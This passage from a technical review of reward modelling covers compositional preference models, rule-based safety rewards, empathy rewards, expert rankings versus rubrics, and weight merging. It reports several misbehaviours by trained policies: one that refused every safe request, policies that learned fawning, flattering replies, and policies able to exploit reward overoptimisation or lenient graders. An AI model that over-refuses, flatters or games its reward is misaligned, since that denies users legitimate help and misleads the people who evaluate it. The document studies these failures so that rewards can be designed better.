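In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of comparison that the review study lacks, though on everyday questions. They built two kinds of reward model from the same language model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, and the same preference pairs. One was an ordinary scalar reward model. The other, which they call a compositional preference model, had Flan-T5 rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and level of detail, and added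 length as a fourteenth. A second compositional model used GPT-3.5 for the ratings.

They put all the features on a common scale and fitted one weight to each by logistic regression. The predicted probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ( λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ₁₄d₁₄ )

where each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature and each λ is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a reward that has only 14 adjustable numbers.

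To see how much the result depended on which pairs were used, they trained two copies of each reward model on separate halves of the data. One copy chose the best of up to 256 answers, and they checked whether the other copy also scored that answer highly. The compositional copies agreed much more closely than the ordinary ones, and their agreement was stable once each had more than about 500 pairs. This is the best direct evidence that compositional structure reduces the number of labels needed. However, the test measures only consistency, so both copies could still be wrong about the same answer.

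The team then tested for overoptimisation. They treated the scores of a general reward model, trained on much more data, as the ground truth. They used this model to relabel the preference pairs, then trained each kind of reward model on the new labels. Next, they had a smaller Flan-T5 write 256 answers to each of 100 prompts and used each newly trained reward model to pick the best of N answers. They checked whether the ground-truth score rose along with the model's own score as N increased.

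The ordinary reward model's score often failed to track the supposed true score. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.67 for the ordinary model and 0.93 for the compositional one. On SHP, a set of online posts and replies, it was 0.06 and 0.93, so using the ordinary model to select from more responses had almost no consistent relation to the true score. A compositional model has only 14 weights, which leaves it little room to learn quirks of its training data. The GPT-3.5 version did better still, at 0.98 or above on both sets, but because of cost the team tested it only up to N = 16, where there is less pressure on the score. The "true" score also came from a learned model, and best-of-N cannot show how a policy might exploit the features if it were trained against them.

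Go and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that choice with an answer picked at random from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's choice beat the random answer 74% of the time and the ordinary model's did so 59% of the time. On SHP the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error. The general reward model trained on more data did better than the Flan-T5 compositional model on both sets, with 83% on HH-RLHF and 62% on SHP, so a large preference dataset was still worth having where one existed.

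A further test helps explain the compositional model's success. When Flan-T5 rated only general helpfulness, its choices won 71% of the time on HH-RLHF. All 14 features together won 74%, a difference about the size of the margin of error. With one feature, the fitted weight doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is positive, so the 71% result required no preference labels. Most of the advantage over the ordinary reward model therefore came from prompting a language model to rate helpfulness. The ordinary model was built on the same language model, but training on a limited set of pairs apparently made poorer use of it.

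Who writes the features may matter less than expected, at least for everyday questions. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose features by comparing texts, then kept those that best helped another language model reconstruct the originals. Fourteen features found this way predicted preferences on SHP as accurately as the 14 that Go and colleagues had written, at about 66%. On HH-RLHF they were less accurate, with 65.5% against 68.9%, and even 50 automatic features remained slightly less accurate than Go and colleagues' 14. Language models are trained on plenty of text about what makes an ordinary answer helpful, but they may be worse at proposing features for a field whose standards seldom appear in print.

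### Rules for safe answers

OpenAI applied the idea to safety, where experts' standards often exist as a written policy. Ordinary preference labels can distort such a policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Fixing a problem like this often requires relabelling the data, but a developer using a feature-based reward can rewrite a rule instead.

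The team turned the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language". A grader (here a language model that estimates the probability that each statement is true) supplied the features. Further features combined these probabilities into five classes, from an ideal answer to one containing disallowed material. There were 18 to 23 features in all, depending on whether the right response was to comply, to refuse plainly or to decline with sympathy. The total reward was

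R = R_general + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where R_general is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight.

No human preferences went into the weights. For about 6,700 prompts, the team had a language model write four answers of known quality. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that gave the disallowed material. The written rules determined the order, and the fitting procedure minimised

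loss = max( 0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better) )

over pairs of answers. The loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the lead is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough.

The rule-based reward used human labels on only 518 answers, which the researchers marked statement by statement to check and improve the grader's instructions. For comparison, the team trained one policy using 518 answers that annotators had rated from 1 to 7, and another using the full set of such ratings for the safety prompts. The scores below are for a medium-sized policy. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers free of disallowed content and the percentage of safe requests that the policy did not refuse.

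| Safety training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 89.9 |
| 518 human-rated answers | 81.5 |
| All the human-rated answers | 85.7 |
| Ideal answers to imitate, no rule-based reward | 92.3 |
| Rule-based reward, weights set by hand | 93.1 |
| Rule-based reward, fitted weights | 94.1 |

Training on 518 rated answers gave a worse balance than using no safety data. The policy refused about 28% of safe requests, compared with 6% for the policy trained with rules and fitted weights. The appendix appears to swap the headings for refusals and unsafe content, which doesn't affect F1. Mu and colleagues suggest that 518 answers were too few for a model to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. They call the comparison a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two sets of 518 answers.

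As with the review summaries, much of the gain came from good examples to imitate. Those examples alone raised F1 from 89.9 to 92.3, and the rule-based reward added another 1.8 points. Fitting the weights added only about a point over setting them by hand at evenly spaced values, which is roughly the margin of error. But with fitted weights, 77% of plain refusals were in the ideal style, compared with 3% for the first hand-set weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised that figure to 68%, so the overall strength of the rules mattered more than their exact proportions. The full human data gave the highest figure, 94%.

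The grader that supplied the reward also helped to produce these scores, which may favour the rule-based policies. However, researchers found a similar pattern when they labelled answers from larger policies without knowing which model had written them. The rule-based policy scored 97.1, the one trained on all the human ratings scored 91.7, and the one with no safety data scored 95.8. The policy trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content in that test but refused about 15% of safe requests. The rule-based policy refused only 3%, and 2.7% of its answers contained disallowed content. Which policy is preferable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and F1 weights the two equally.

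The team's first attempt with human data had gone much worse, producing a policy that refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts had an unwarranted refusal among the low-rated answers. This gave the reward model too few examples to learn to penalise such refusals. A rule against refusing safe requests penalises every unwarranted refusal, however rarely one appears in the training data.

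### Features taken from a psychological theory

Features can also come from published theory. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward for emotional support on the Empathy Cycle, which the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard set out in 1981. In this theory, a supporter first understands what another person feels (resonation), then conveys that understanding (expression), and the other person perceives it (reception). The policy writes a private analysis of the user's situation before replying. GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for resonation and the reply for expression and reception, using written criteria for each.

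PERM takes the harmonic mean of the three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, while an ordinary average would give 0.70, so a warm reply that misunderstands the user cannot score well. A fourth score, from a bystander's viewpoint, covers clarity, accuracy and freedom from flattery. PERM subtracts half the gap between this score and 1 from the reward. The method uses no preference pairs and fits no weights.

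Wang and colleagues also compared a specialised reward model directly with a general one, which the creative-writing studies did not do. They trained the same policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, once with PERM and once with a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. On EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence that a language model marks out of 100, the policy scored 60.1 before training, 62.3 after training with the general model and 66.6 with PERM. PERM improved a stronger policy, Qwen3-4B, by less, from 83.1 to 85.7.

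Sixty-eight people also compared replies from the PERM policy with those from the policy trained with the general reward. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, they judged that the PERM policy handled the situation better 72% of the time and preferred it for empathy 67% of the time. On dialogues like those used in training, the figures were 61% and 50%. The specialised reward therefore produced better replies overall, though people did not always find them more empathetic.

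The comparison does not show how much the psychology contributed, because PERM's scores came from GPT-4o-mini while the rival reward came from a scalar model. Wang and colleagues did not try asking GPT-4o-mini for a single empathy score, and the Flan-T5 results suggest that one broad question might have produced much of the gain.

### When experts leave out a feature

A feature-based reward gives the same score to any two answers with the same features. The seven features for review summaries include coverage of the product's aspects, but not how serious each aspect is. If one reviewer reports that a charger overheats and another dislikes its colour, a summary that leaves out the overheating could score as well as one that leaves out the colour. More preference pairs would not fix this, because they can only change how the reward uses the features it has. An ordinary reward model takes the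 whole text as input and could in principle learn that safety warnings matter, given enough pairs.

PERM provides some evidence of how much each feature contributes, because Wang and colleagues retrained the policy with each component removed in turn. Without resonation, the EQ-Bench3 score fell from 66.6 to 62.3, the same as with the general reward model. Without expression it fell only to 66.2, and without reception to 65.6. The theory treats all three as parts of empathy, but most of the measured benefit came from resonation. Experts can evidently choose a feature that matters in theory but does little to improve the reward.

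Removing the bystander score, by contrast, raised warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered practical emotional intelligence, which includes giving useful guidance, from 13.4 to 12.5. The policy tended to give fawning replies that did not address the user's problem. A quality left out of the reward may therefore get worse, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the remaining features favour.

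Mu and colleagues accept that rules suit behaviour people can describe explicitly, and that a high-quality essay is much harder to break down. They suggest using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, and a reward model trained on human preferences for qualities like coherence. Rubrics, a later form of such rules, can vary the criteria from prompt to prompt, which helps when no short list fits a whole field.

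### When the scoring model misreads a feature

Naming a feature doesn't give a language model the knowledge to score it. Go and colleagues include an answer stating that Lucifer is called the morning star because it is the brightest star in the sky. The morning star is the planet Venus, yet GPT-3.5 rated the answer's factuality well above average. Expert-chosen features supply a field's standards, but the facts needed to apply them still have to come from the scoring model or from documents it can consult.

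The size of the scoring model can matter a great deal. Mu and colleagues tested four scoring models on the 518 hand-marked answers and found average accuracies of 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, from the smallest to the largest. Despite its 75% average, the second-largest was right only 29% of the time about whether an answer stated an inability to comply, and 10% of the time about whether a refusal contained extra material. With the smallest model, the combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on safe requests, even after fitting, compared with 1.5% with the largest. Policies trained with smaller scoring models also refused more safe requests.

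Fitting the weights can partly compensate for poor feature scoring, since a feature scored almost at random will not help predict preferences and will tend to receive little weight. But the weights then reflect the scoring model's abilities as well as people's preferences. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness had the largest weight when GPT-3.5 did the scoring (0.25) and almost none when Flan-T5 did (0.04). Readability had a weight of 0.18 with GPT-3.5 and −0.12 with Flan-T5. The people and their choices were the same both times, so the negative weight is not evidence that they disliked readable answers. Many of the features also overlap, so the fit can shift weight between them. Developers should therefore be cautious about using the weights to infer what experts value.

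Nath and colleagues warn that Mistral-7B's success with review summaries may not carry over to other fields without further training. Current language models are far more capable, and many would score these seven features better, but a developer still has to check the scores in each new field. Experts can check them directly by labelling individual features, as the OpenAI researchers did with their 518 answers. A team with only a few hundred expert judgements may get more from using them for such checks than for preference pairs. In both the review and safety studies, weights chosen without human preferences gave results close to the best.

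## Should experts rank answers or write the grading criteria?

Experts can put their knowledge into a reward model by ranking answers or by writing criteria for what a good answer should contain. A reward model trained on rankings has to infer the experts' reasons from many pairs of answers, whereas experts who write criteria give their reasons directly, and a grader checks each answer against the criteria. Expert time is expensive, so developers have to decide how to divide it between the two tasks.

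Grading criteria are usually the better choice where experts can explain what makes an answer right, as they can in much of medicine, law and finance. Rankings suit qualities that experts can recognise but not describe. The evidence for criteria is fairly strong, but most of it compares them with cheaper kinds of reward rather than with expert rankings.

### What specialists add when they rank

People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert gives this as a main reason preference data works so well. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected such choices for NVIDIA. More than 6,400 annotators compared 40,476 pairs of answers, and specialists handled just over half of the pairs. Pairs on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) went to people with relevant degrees, pairs on code to people with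 software-engineering experience, and pairs in languages other than English to fluent speakers. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

Specialists agreed with one another about as well as general annotators did. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.89 for STEM and 0.90 for both code and general questions. These figures are inflated because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. General annotators did not label the specialists' pairs, so the data cannot show how often a specialist would overrule a layperson.

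They trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each group's pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above one with subtle errors, even when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. JudgeBench tests whether it can pick out correct answers to hard questions. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

| Training pairs | Pairs collected | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, all | JudgeBench, code |
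|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| STEM specialists | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code specialists | 8,857 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

Training on the STEM specialists' pairs worked about as well as training on nearly four times as many general pairs, which suggests that each specialist pair was more useful. But the two sets also had different questions, which may explain some of the advantage.

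The code specialists' pairs gave the lowest score on JudgeBench's code questions. They trailed the general pairs by only two questions, in a section that seems to have just 42, but the result is still disappointing for labels from working programmers. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions were the cause. They asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measure only correctness. Since a preference label doesn't record the annotator's reasons, a developer who later wants to reward correctness alone cannot separate it from the other criteria.

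Specialist labels may still have helped in training. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama policy with the reward model built on general, STEM and code pairs. The policy's score on the coding part of WildBench, a test built from real user requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. Training with an earlier reward model, whose data had left out code, raised the score only to 57.6. The two policies were level on planning tasks. The newer reward model also had about three and a half times as many training pairs, so specialist labels were not the only difference between the two reward models.

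### What an hour of expert time buys

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes the work at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. On one project, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal, with each task taking several hours.

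Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to write the criteria for one question and 15 minutes to compare two answers. At $400 an hour, the criteria cost $1,200 and the comparison costs $100, or $300 if three lawyers judge each pair. With three lawyers per pair, even the 940 pairs used to train the reward model for review summaries would cost $282,000. Criteria for 1,000 questions would cost $1.2 million.

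Comparisons look cheaper than criteria but go out of date sooner. Lambert explains that preference labels work best on answers from the model in training or closely related models, so developers often collect new labels as the model changes. He describes a fairly small contract as costing about $500,000 over six weeks, with more of the early batches discarded than of the later ones. A criterion that states the correct deadline for an appeal applies to any model's answer. It may still need revising, but *Rubricon* (2026) argues that developers should check whether criteria still work on answers from stronger models before paying experts to edit them.

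However, criteria written for one question usually can't be used to grade another, while a reward model trained on pairs of answers can score prompts that nobody has labelled. A developer who wants criteria for every training prompt therefore has to pay for more whenever prompts are added. Grading adds little to the cost. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step training run on prompts with expert-curated criteria in which the grader cost about $12.

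### When experts cannot explain their judgements

Paying experts for criteria makes sense only if they can say what they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry. The experts first scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, rating six qualities including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and the reasons for their scores on several examples.

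The team tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model give each proposal the exact score a particular expert had given. With no information about the expert, the model matched one person's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The team also tried showing it examples, fine-tuning it, and model editing, which makes small targeted changes to the model's weights. The best method for each expert matched between 23% and 46% of their scores.

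The team also used model editing to vary what the model learned about each expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Accuracy fell by about three points on average, and for one expert it fell from 32% to 18%. Adding the expert's reasoning on examples did not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgement was tacit. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so some descriptions may be rationalisations.

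This is a reason to be cautious about stated criteria, but it is only indirect evidence about rubrics. The criteria were used to change a small model's weights, whereas a rubric is given to a grader that checks each criterion in turn. An expert's general account of how they judge innovativeness is also much vaguer than a criterion written for one question.

The experts' judgements also changed over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the percentages reported are multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. If the figure is roughly right, exact agreement was a very demanding target, because the experts matched their own earlier scores less often than the best model matched the scores of the expert who was easiest to predict.

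Using exact scores as the target also made the experts look further apart than rankings might have. Two experts can put proposals in the same order even if one is always a point harsher, and rankings ignore that difference. Rankings would not remove real disagreement about what counts as innovative, though. On innovativeness, the edited models matched the experts' scores only 4% of the time, worse than random guessing on any scale of up to 24 points. The models probably gave scores that the experts seldom used. They did much better on technical validity, at 36%, which Lin and colleagues say is because a reader can judge it largely from the proposal itself.

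### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A doctor might write these criteria for the reply.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care for the baby | +10 |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance, such as difficulty breathing | +5 |
| Suggests giving the baby aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 |

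The grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The usual reward adds up the weights of the criteria met, including any penalties, and divides by the total positive weight:

reward = clip( ( w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ ) / ( total of the positive weights ), 0, 1 )

where m is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and "clip" moves any result below 0 up to 0 and any result above 1 down to 1. Here the total positive weight is 15. A reply that meets both positive criteria and does not mention aspirin scores 15/15, or 1. One that recommends urgent care and aspirin scores (10 − 8)/15, or 0.13. One that lists the warning signs and recommends aspirin comes to (5 − 8)/15, or −0.2, which the clip raises to 0.

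A vague, friendly reply that meets none of the criteria also scores 0, so a useless reply gets the same reward as a dangerous one. The penalty has no effect on a reply that has earned no points. A developer can avoid this by removing the lower limit on the score or by turning the penalty into a positive criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If urgent care is essential and the warning signs are important, the vague reply scores 0.9/2.6, or 0.35, and the reply with warning signs and aspirin scores 0.27. The vague reply now correctly ranks higher, but it earns about a third of the marks without saying anything useful.

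A graded score has a practical advantage over pass or fail. Many developers now train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* calculates that a policy with a 10% chance of passing will fail all eight attempts at a prompt 43% of the time. A rubric can still score some of those failures higher than others, which gives the policy something to learn from.

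The wording of the criteria matters because the grader applies them literally. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write criteria at Surge AI, which sells expert data. The experts read several answers, restate what the user wants, and draft the criteria. They grade a sample answer by hand and check that the grader reaches the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the verdict should change and check again. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The expert had to define alliteration as repeated initial consonant sounds on stressed syllables. Even a good criterion can fail if the grader is lenient. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders giving credit for content missing from the answer, which a policy can learn to exploit.

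Mehta and colleagues also advise including the correct answer in any factual criterion, so that the grader does not have to remember it. If the criterion states the correct dose, for example, the grader only has to check whether the reply recommends it. Criteria can therefore supply a field's facts as well as its standards, which a short list of general features cannot.

### Criteria from physicians, lawyers and financiers

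HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, has the largest public collection of expert criteria in medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or when to send someone for urgent care, and adds or subtracts a set number of points.

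A separate version, HealthBench Consensus, uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. In OpenAI's published results, seven of its models scored 83% to 93% on this version and 32% to 60% on the full test. GPT-4o scored 89% and 32%, respectively. Nearly all the models therefore met the standards that physicians had agreed on, and most of the differences between models came from other criteria, some of which may reflect one physician's view. A developer who trained only on consensus criteria would have a more trustworthy reward, but a capable policy would have little left to learn from it. At least three physicians review every example in OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides.

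Physicians can write demanding criteria without being able to meet them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians' unaided answers scored below those of the models OpenAI tested. OpenAI points out that doctors do not normally answer questions in a chatbot's style, so the result is a poor measure of their medical skill. But it suggests that doctors' time is better spent judging answers than writing them for a policy to imitate.

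*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work and 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 for each question. The experts had to place each criterion in one of six categories, from critically important to critically detrimental, before giving it a weight from −10 to 10. One criterion penalises answers that discuss an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The experts were encouraged to indicate the jurisdiction, since a correct answer in one country may be wrong in another.

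Independent experts who reviewed the finished criteria accepted 93.9% of them as valid. Agreement on the grading was much lower, which shows that answering yes-or-no questions still requires judgement. Two experts who checked the same answers against the same criteria reached a kappa of 0.59, and two of the three language models tested agreed with the experts about equally well, at 0.60 and 0.61. Akyürek and colleagues report that agreement was still better than for HealthBench. The NVIDIA rankings had a kappa of about 0.9, but that team removed the worst disagreements before measuring it, so the figure does not show that ranking is more reliable.

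### Gains over direct scoring

A developer could skip the criteria and ask a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt using a reference answer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The policy trained with criteria scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the one trained with direct scores. A similar experiment in science gave a gain of up to 7% on a hard multiple-choice test, where the score did not depend on a grader's opinion.

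Criteria worked best when the grader read them all and then gave a single score. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion with fixed weights did slightly worse, though it makes the reason for a low score easier to find. One fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Seven fixed features were enough for review summaries, probably because every summary served the same purpose, whereas medical questions vary much more.

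A smaller experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts that already had physicians' criteria, and tested the policies on 1,000 others.

| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by o3-mini without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by o3-mini with a reference answer | 35.9% |

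The physicians' criteria added nearly 11 points to direct scoring. A reference answer alone gave most of that gain, so much of the benefit came from giving the grader expert knowledge in any form. Training the policy to imitate expert answers gave a score of only 20.4%. A good expert answer may therefore help more if a language model turns it into criteria than if the policy imitates it.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the criteria, which o3-mini had written from reference answers. The full set scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while keeping them all but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls, which penalise mistakes, made no difference. They suggest that language models find useful pitfalls hard to write because they have to anticipate the mistakes a policy will make. An expert who has seen many bad answers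 may do better, and writing pitfalls is perhaps the best use of a physician's time.

### Can a language model write the criteria instead?

On HealthBench, criteria that o3-mini wrote with a reference answer did at least as well as physicians' criteria, so a developer might consider doing without the physicians. The 1.1-point difference is too small to matter, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one of the paper's tables and 37.2% in another. In a related test, GPT-4o's criteria, written without a reference answer, reached 34.2%, almost level with the physicians'. The physicians' criteria should have had an advantage, because physicians also wrote the criteria for the final test.

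In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, favouring pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or contained flawed reasoning. Human annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Language models then chose the better answer in each pair using no criteria, criteria they wrote themselves, or the human criteria.

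| Language model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Having a model write more criteria did not help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many of its own criteria it used, but scored 75% with two human-written criteria and 85% with eight. The automatic methods missed between 46% and 74% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones.

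The models tended to miss requirements that the prompt did not mention. One user asked for the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to request the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so the model preferred an answer that made up a 3% rate. Another user asked for a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written criteria required the answer to state that this was unrealistic, while the model's criteria required specific software libraries.

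The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, so a missing criterion often reversed the verdict. In training, a policy produces many ordinary answers, and a mediocre list of criteria can still rank most of them correctly. Reference answers also affected Gunjal and colleagues' results, and the models in RubricBench had none. Model-written criteria are therefore good enough for much of the training data but are likely to fail when an answer looks right but is wrong. Those cases matter a great deal in medicine and law, but RubricBench covers general chat, code, science and safety, and its annotators were not practising doctors or lawyers.

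*RubricRAG* (2026) provides some evidence of the same weakness in medicine. It compares model-written criteria with HealthBench's and reports that the models captured some of the general intent but missed clinically grounded details. In Gunjal and colleagues' science data, one question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word does not exist and is probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", but o3-mini wrote a criterion requiring the answer to explain how immulcifiers work. A chemist would have corrected the question, but a policy that did so might have lost marks.

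More recent models may write better criteria. The gap in RubricBench was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, but at 22 points it was still large, and it did not shrink steadily as models improved.

### Expert criteria in training during 2026

AI companies are paying for expert criteria but give few details of how they use them. The Chinese feature on Mercor puts total spending on professionals who write such criteria in the billions of dollars and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the clients Mercor has had. In January 2026, OpenAI told the healthcare news outlet Becker's that 260 physicians had helped develop ChatGPT Health and that many of them had also worked on HealthBench (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*). OpenAI did not say whether it used their criteria as training rewards.

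Companies that sell expert data have published more. Surge AI's experts wrote criteria for 1,000 training prompts, mainly business writing and scheduling, with a median of 19 criteria per prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these criteria met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on unseen prompts, and it gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside instruction-following tests. Mehta and colleagues compare these results with the model before training, so they show that expert criteria work, but not that they work better than cheaper ones. Surge AI also has a financial interest in the answer.

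The investment company Vanguard used far less expert time. Its experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their verdicts. The team turned these explanations into four weighted criteria that apply to every query. The reward combined a grader's score on these criteria with a direct measure of whether the search found the right documents. The trained model found relevant documents up to 6% more often than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. However, the test used a public set of general questions, so it does not show how well the criteria capture financial knowledge.

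### Which knowledge suits which form

Written criteria suit knowledge that an expert can state and a grader can check from the text, such as a drug's maximum dose, a filing deadline or the need to ask for a missing interest rate. A reward model learns such facts slowly from rankings, whereas a grader needs only one written criterion for each, which an expert can correct when the guidelines change.

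Rankings make more sense when experts agree on which answer is better but give poor or conflicting reasons. This is probably true of innovativeness in a business plan and of good prose. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no criteria may not capture quality in creative writing. But if experts also disagree about the order, a reward model trained on their combined choices will learn a compromise that none of them may hold.

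Most fields contain both kinds of knowledge. For example, a letter telling a patient about a serious diagnosis has to describe the treatment options correctly and strike the right tone. A doctor can write criteria for the treatment options, but may only be able to judge the tone by comparing drafts. A developer could use criteria for the medical content and a reward model trained on rankings for the tone, much as OpenAI combined its safety rules with a general helpfulness reward.

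Developers often can't know in advance how much of their judgement experts can explain, but they can find out with a small trial that follows Vanguard's procedure of collecting judgements first and reasons afterwards. A developer could have experts choose the better answer in a hundred or so pairs and explain each choice, write criteria from the explanations for half the pairs, and check whether a grader using those criteria picks the same winners in the other half. If it does, the developer can spend the rest of the budget on criteria. If the grader often picks the wrong answer and the experts can't say what the criteria are missing, they should carry on ranking. Some of the experts should also judge the same pairs twice, a few months apart, because a reward model can't be expected to agree with them more reliably than they agree with themselves.

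## Can a reward model gain domain knowledge without expert preference labels?

Ranking answers and writing criteria both take experts' time, but much of what experts know is already in textbooks, guidelines and exam commentaries, and in language models trained on such text. A developer can add that knowledge to a reward model by averaging the reward model's weights with those of a specialist language model, or by checking answers against reference material.

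Both methods have raised accuracy with few or no expert preference labels. Averaging has worked in mathematics and programming. Reference material has helped in medicine and finance, although studies differ on how much of the gain comes from the material itself. Both methods mainly supply facts and do much less to teach a reward model how professionals weigh one quality against another.

### Merging a reward model with a specialist language model

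Specialist language models are easier to find than specialist preference pairs, because developers train these models on worked solutions and publish many of them. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore merges a general reward model with a mathematics model. Both were built from the same pretrained network, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, a stack of transformer layers, which process those numbers, and an output layer, which predicts the next token. DogeRM discards the mathematics model's output layer and keeps the reward model's scoring layer in its place. It averages the transformer layers one weight at a time:

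merged weight = λ × specialist weight + (1 − λ) × reward-model weight

It treats the embeddings of shared tokens in the same way, and copies the embedding of any token that only one model has.

Suppose a weight was 0.50 after pretraining, mathematics training raised it to 0.60, and reward training lowered it to 0.46. With λ at 0.35, the merged weight is 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.46, or 0.509. Starting from 0.50 and adding 35% of the first change and 65% of the second gives the same number. The merged model therefore has a diluted version of what each model learned. The two models need a common ancestor because otherwise weights at the same position in each network could have unrelated functions.

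The table gives results for λ = 0.35. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and MBPP of short Python tasks. Each reward model chose from 16 answers written by a LLaMA-2 chat model.

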